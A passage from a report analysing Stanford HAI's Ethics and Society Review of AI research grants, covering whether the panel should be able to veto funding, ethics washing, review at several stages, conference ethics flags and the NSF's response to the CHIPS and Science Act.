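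The best later evidence is a single case, the chemical-toxicity project, whose team returned to the ESR voluntarily. Stanford HAI's account of the case cites a 2022 article by Sadasivan Shankar and Richard Zare on the perils of using machine learning to design chemicals. *Toward a framework for risk mitigation of potential misuse of artificial intelligence* (Trotsyuk, Waeiss and colleagues, November 2024) apparently presents the resulting framework on misuse in biomedicine. The framework is meant for researchers and covers misuses including bioweapon development, authoritarian surveillance and abuse of privacy. Scott Hadly, writing for Stanford HAI, says it also includes protocols for stopping a project or actor when the risks outweigh the benefits.

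The team's decision to go back is stronger evidence than a survey answer because it is something the researchers did. But it is one case out of more than 160, and the ESR's own team chose it for a letter recommending ethical review to a federal agency. Trotsyuk and colleagues' framework has 22 authors, including three of the ESR's four co-chairs, so it is partly the ESR's own product. Stanford HAI does not report whether the chemistry team changed its algorithm or restricted who could use it.

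## Whether the panel should hold power over funding, and whether early review is enough

An ethics panel can coach researchers by suggesting improvements they are free to ignore, or it can act as a gatekeeper and decide whether a project goes ahead. The ESR's founders wanted their panel to coach. The panel cannot refuse a grant, but it can delay one and advise HAI against it.

The panel's roles as coach and gatekeeper conflict because it relies on applicants to describe their own projects. A team that discloses a harmful use of its algorithm can get help with it, but also gives the panel a reason to refuse the grant, so the team may prefer to write about something milder. Yet a purely advisory service would bring back the self-selection that the founders wanted to avoid. Bernstein and colleagues describe the balance between coaching and gatekeeping as unsettled.

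The European Union combines the two roles on a much larger scale. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* covers 8,482 proposals in line for funding from two EU programs between 2016 and 2019. About 42% raised no ethics issues or had dealt with them adequately, and ethics experts attached conditions to the rest. The experts can also reject a proposal, but very rarely do. A funder can evidently give reviewers this power without many rejections, but these figures don't show how many applicants played down a risk because they knew reviewers had it.

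### The power to reject

In the first-year survey, the founders asked grantees whether the ESR "should be empowered to reject an especially ethically problematic proposal." Respondents generally agreed, and nobody disagreed moderately or strongly. The wording made agreement easy, because few people would defend an especially problematic proposal and the question left open who would decide which proposals qualified.

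In the interviews, 11 people agreed to some degree that the panel should hold power over funding, but five of them urged the ESR to put iteration first and reject only researchers who still refused to engage with the panel after some documented point. Under that rule, the panel could not reject a cooperative team whose project remained dangerous after every reasonable precaution, which is where a veto would matter most.

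The doubters were mostly engineers. One feared review would turn into a "weighted score" of scientific merit and societal good. HAI has since moved a little in that direction by listing the ESR's recommendation among the selection criteria for its 2026 seed grants. Another thought troubling research would happen anyway, and that it was more important to investigate the problem than to stop people working on it. A third would halt a project that was visibly hurting people, but would not halt one over "concern about what something could be."

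This last standard would leave the panel almost nothing to reject, since the ESR exists to consider harms that haven't happened yet. The worry behind it is still reasonable, because refusing a project means giving up its research now to avoid a harm that may never come. The claim that research will happen anyway is more persuasive for a study of a danger than for a tool that creates one. A panel can often treat the two differently without a veto, for instance by asking a team to publish its findings but restrict access to its model.

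A medical researcher asked who would take the blame for a bad decision. The researcher said an IRB that passed too many harmful experiments would be "in real trouble," but the ESR faced no such consequences, so it wasn't clear how much authority it should have. The founders expect the public to criticize the ESR if it misses something, such as racial bias in an algorithm that decides which patients need care first. They suggest the panel might then acknowledge the problem in a short statement and reflect on how to do better, which is a light penalty for a body that could end someone's project.

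Heavier penalties would also have a drawback. If critics blame panelists for the harms they miss but never for the good research they stop, panelists will refuse more often, as the engineers feared. This is a reason to leave the decision with HAI, which is accountable for what it funds and also loses something when it rejects good research.

Other interviewees wanted the panel to do more. Four expected it to weigh a project's harms against its benefits, and one of them, an earth scientist, said investigators often aren't qualified to do this themselves. The effect of a power to block funding would depend on who held it. At least one panelist wanted to veto several projects, but the ESR eventually supported all 41 it reviewed in its first year. If a single panelist could have blocked a grant, some of those teams might have lost their funding.

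### Academic freedom and legitimacy

The founders respond to concerns about academic freedom by saying that researchers can go to another funder. That reply holds only because the review is easy to avoid, and the team with the most dangerous project has the most reason to avoid it.

If many funders adopted the rule, their panels might also all make the same mistakes. Suppose three funders each have a panel with a 20% chance of refusing an unconventional but sound project. All three would refuse it less than 1% of the time if they judged independently, but 20% of the time if they shared the same assumptions and always agreed. The founders want to give other universities their instructions, rubrics and example cases, which would make it easier to start a panel but also make the panels more likely to agree.

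The founders propose that the ESR publish the principles it applies, which would at least let researchers contest them. They admit they have not settled how much mitigation is enough.

Widespread adoption is still hypothetical. In 2021 the founders reported interest from companies and from other areas of research at Stanford, including elections, bioengineering and sustainability. They expected that a panel with 100 or 400 proposals would need staff or junior researchers to sort them first, which might halve the number that faculty read. In their 2024 letter to the NSF, the ESR team and Stanford HAI describe the review as a requirement for HAI's grants and name no other funder that uses it.

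A researcher who struggles to get past the panel may also ask what entitles its members to judge. The founders address this by choosing respected faculty from across the campus, so that even a frustrated applicant will regard them as reputable. That may satisfy a colleague, but it offers less assurance to a worker whose employer buys a stress sensor. The 2021–2022 panel also included two staff members from Stanford's ethics programs, but Stanford lists no panelist from outside the university.

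One argument for expert review is that experts notice more than applicants do. In the 4,936 Horizon 2020 proposals that received conditions, applicants identified 8,002 ethics issues and experts identified 18,283. The comparison favors the experts, because the researchers treated the experts' judgment as the gold standard and left out proposals that needed no conditions, including any where applicants had dealt with the issues well. The gap was widest for work with non-EU countries and for environment, health and safety, areas that often involve legal documents. Misuse rarely came up. Like the ESR's first-year counts, these figures support having a second reader, but they are weak evidence that professors can foresee harm to society.

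Other people may foresee some of the harm better. *Looking before we leap* (2022), the Ada Lovelace Institute's British study of how research ethics committees handle AI, recommends including the perspectives of people the research will ultimately affect. Stanford HAI's letter describes a project on diagnosing cancer that raised fears that insurers would use the tool to deny claims. A patient who had fought such a denial might know what evidence insurers rely on, and so which feature of the tool to change.

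A permanent seat for that patient would help less with the next proposal, which might concern schools or hiring. The panel could instead consult different people about different projects. This would take time, and some applicants would object to outsiders reading their unpublished ideas.

### Compliance without change

The founders acknowledge that a panel that is too lenient would encourage ethics washing, which means adopting the appearance of ethical review while carrying on as before. But the engineer who called the last round of questions "busy work" was complaining about too much review, saying that the exchange "felt very IRB" and made thinking about ethics seem like a chore. Pressing researchers harder therefore doesn't guarantee a better result, because when questions can't affect a design, researchers mostly just learn how to answer them.

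The founders prefer to rely on flexibility. No regulation tells the ESR what to ask, so panelists can drop a question that turns out to be misguided. The founders have also considered replacing the written reply with a short meeting, which would make stock answers harder to give but take more of the panel's time. However, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a flexible panel is making a sensible exception or a lenient one. Interviewers asked grantees whether the ESR should publish summaries of its recommendations. Publishing them, perhaps after a project ended, would let others compare what the researchers had promised with what they did.

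Few outsiders apart from the Data Ethics Club seem to have criticized the ESR by name, but there is broader criticism of ethics review. *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* (Dawson, Lignou and colleagues, 2019) argues that for some researchers, ethics review has become a "tick box" exercise, a hurdle to clear before work can begin. The paper predates the ESR, so it is an open question how far this criticism applies to a process that the founders designed partly to avoid that outcome.

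AI conferences provide the best evidence on whether researchers act on ethical objections after reviewers no longer have power over them. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) publishes its submissions and reviews, and reviewers can flag a paper for ethics review by ticking a box. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) found 2,498 flagged submissions, of which 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. The study matched 446 of those with later public versions and checked whether the researchers had changed the part that drew the objection.

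In 217 cases the authors changed nothing relevant, and in another 153 they mainly changed how they wrote about the problem. Only 76, or 17%, changed their methods or procedures, for example by removing identifiers or adding safety evaluations. Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the paper was rejected.

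The ESR panel loses its leverage over a team at a similar point, when HAI releases the money. The tutoring team promised to design for a teacher in the room, but once it had the grant, keeping that promise was largely up to the team. The 17% figure is still a poor forecast for Stanford, because experiments are usually finished by the time conference reviewers object, while ESR applicants can still change their plans. The ESR's teams had also won their grants rather than lost a competition.

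The figure is also an uncertain measure of what conference flags achieve. Some objections may have been mistaken, and some of the 76 teams may have changed course for other reasons. However, 1,411 of the rejected or withdrawn papers had no confirmed later version. If flags led authors to abandon even one in ten of those, that would be about 141 projects, nearly twice the 76 that visibly changed.

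Nishi and colleagues want conferences to review ethics before authors submit a full paper, and to require authors to disclose past ethics flags when they resubmit. The ESR already reviews projects early, and it could adapt the disclosure rule by asking teams to attach their ESR commitments when they next apply for funding.

### One review or several

One weakness of early review is that researchers know least about their project at the start. The Ada Lovelace Institute drew on existing literature, workshops with 42 people from AI and data science institutions, and eight interviews with experts. It concluded that many harms become evident only at later stages, and that a single committee would struggle to predict some of them, such as wider misuse. It recommends that committees experiment with reviewing high-risk projects several times, for example when researchers collect data and again when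 they publish.

The stress sensor shows what review at several stages could add. Before funding, a panel can ask whether readings need to leave the wearer's device. During data collection, it could check whether the volunteers resemble the workers who might eventually wear the sensor. Before publication, the team would know how accurate the sensor was, and the panel could discuss whether releasing the code would help a manufacturer remove the privacy protections, a question nobody could have answered well at the proposal stage.

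Extra reviews would add work for committees whose members, according to the institute, are often unpaid and short of time and training. Limiting the extra reviews to high-risk projects helps, but someone has to identify those projects early. A project that looks harmless at first and becomes dangerous later would miss the later reviews unless researchers had to report changes.

The institute was writing about ordinary research ethics committees. It also recommends that funders require statements on societal impact, which HAI already did. *Ten simple rules for building and maintaining a responsible data science workflow* similarly cites the ESR as an example of reflection early in research, while urging teams to keep discussing ethics throughout.

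The founders planned to revisit projects after they were funded. Researchers must amend an IRB protocol if their design changes, and the protocol expires after a fixed period, such as three years. For the ESR, the founders wanted grantees to include a brief update in their annual report to HAI on whether the project had changed in ways that called for another conversation. It is unclear whether this ever started. The 2024 letter to the NSF describes the process from the first statement to the final recommendation but does not mention annual updates.

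A large funder can also set ethics conditions that fall due after it has agreed to fund a project. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* reports that about two-thirds of the 31,720 requirements experts imposed were due after the grant agreement, typically within the first year. For about 5% of the proposals with conditions, the experts also required an independent ethics adviser. The paper has no evidence on whether these measures improved outcomes.

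HAI could most easily repeat the review for its large Hoffman-Yee grants, because it pays them in stages and the panel could look at a project again before the later money is released. A second full review of every seed grant would be harder to justify. Dawson and colleagues propose retrospective review as a complement to early review, and for seed grants it might be enough for the ESR to do this with a sample of finished projects. That would be too late to prevent harm from those projects, but panelists would learn which of their worries had been justified.

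### The proposal to the National Science Foundation

In 2022 Congress gave the NSF two years to revise its instructions so that applicants would address ethical and societal considerations where these apply. Under *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, applicants may either describe "readily foreseeable or quantifiable risks to society" and a plan to reduce them, or assert that no foreseeable implications are apparent. The second option is more lenient than the ESR, which expects mitigations. Congress went further than the ESR team's letter in directing the NSF to encourage grantees to update their thinking about risks in annual reports.

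The two years ended on August 9, 2024. NSF was still collecting advice 18 days later, when it published its *Request for Information on the CHIPS and Science Act Section 10343* (2024). The ESR team replied on November 15, the last day for comments. Stanford University lists an NSF grant among the ESR's sources of support, so the team was writing to one of its own funders.

The Stanford HAI letter proposes asking about harm in the Broader Impacts statement, where NSF applicants already describe benefits. The NSF would turn its examples of benefits into examples of harm, such as damage to people's wellbeing or a loss of trust in science. Reviewers would consider how likely the work was to harm society, whether the researchers had a way to detect harm, and whether they were qualified to deal with it. The Stanford team suggested adding one or two reviewers to existing panels, which might take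 less time than setting up a separate process.

The NSF proposal would take fewer resources than the Stanford process, but it would lose much of the coaching. HAI's applicants originally went through the ESR after merit review, when they had a good chance of funding and could still revise. Under the NSF proposal, reviewers would consider harm as part of merit review, much as the engineer who spoke of a "weighted score" feared. Applicants competing for a grant would then have a strong reason to understate their risks.

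The NSF's later changes have mostly not followed the ESR team's proposals. The National Science Board (2025), which sets the agency's merit review policy, recommended renaming the Broader Impacts criterion "Societal Benefits," which gives applicants less reason to mention harm. In its survey of NSF staff, 61% said they gave more weight to intellectual merit than to broader impacts, and only 53% found it clear how to assess broader impacts. A question about harm could therefore get little attention if the NSF added it to that criterion. The ESR team had also asked for additional reviewers, but new rules in December 2025 cut the minimum number of outside reviews from three to two and made review panels optional, according to COSSA's *National Science Board Releases Anticipated Merit Review Report*.

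The NSF has amended its proposal guide to carry out another section of the same act, which restricts funding for universities that have contracts with Confucius Institutes. In June 2026 it released a draft to replace the guide. *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG* (Cobb, 2026) summarizes the changes most relevant to biologists and other researchers, including new rules on research security, public access to papers and the termination of grants. None of these changes would ask applicants how their work could harm society, but the summary doesn't cover the whole draft. Comments closed on August 24, and the NSF (2026) planned another 30-day comment period before issuing the final version in early or mid-fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026.
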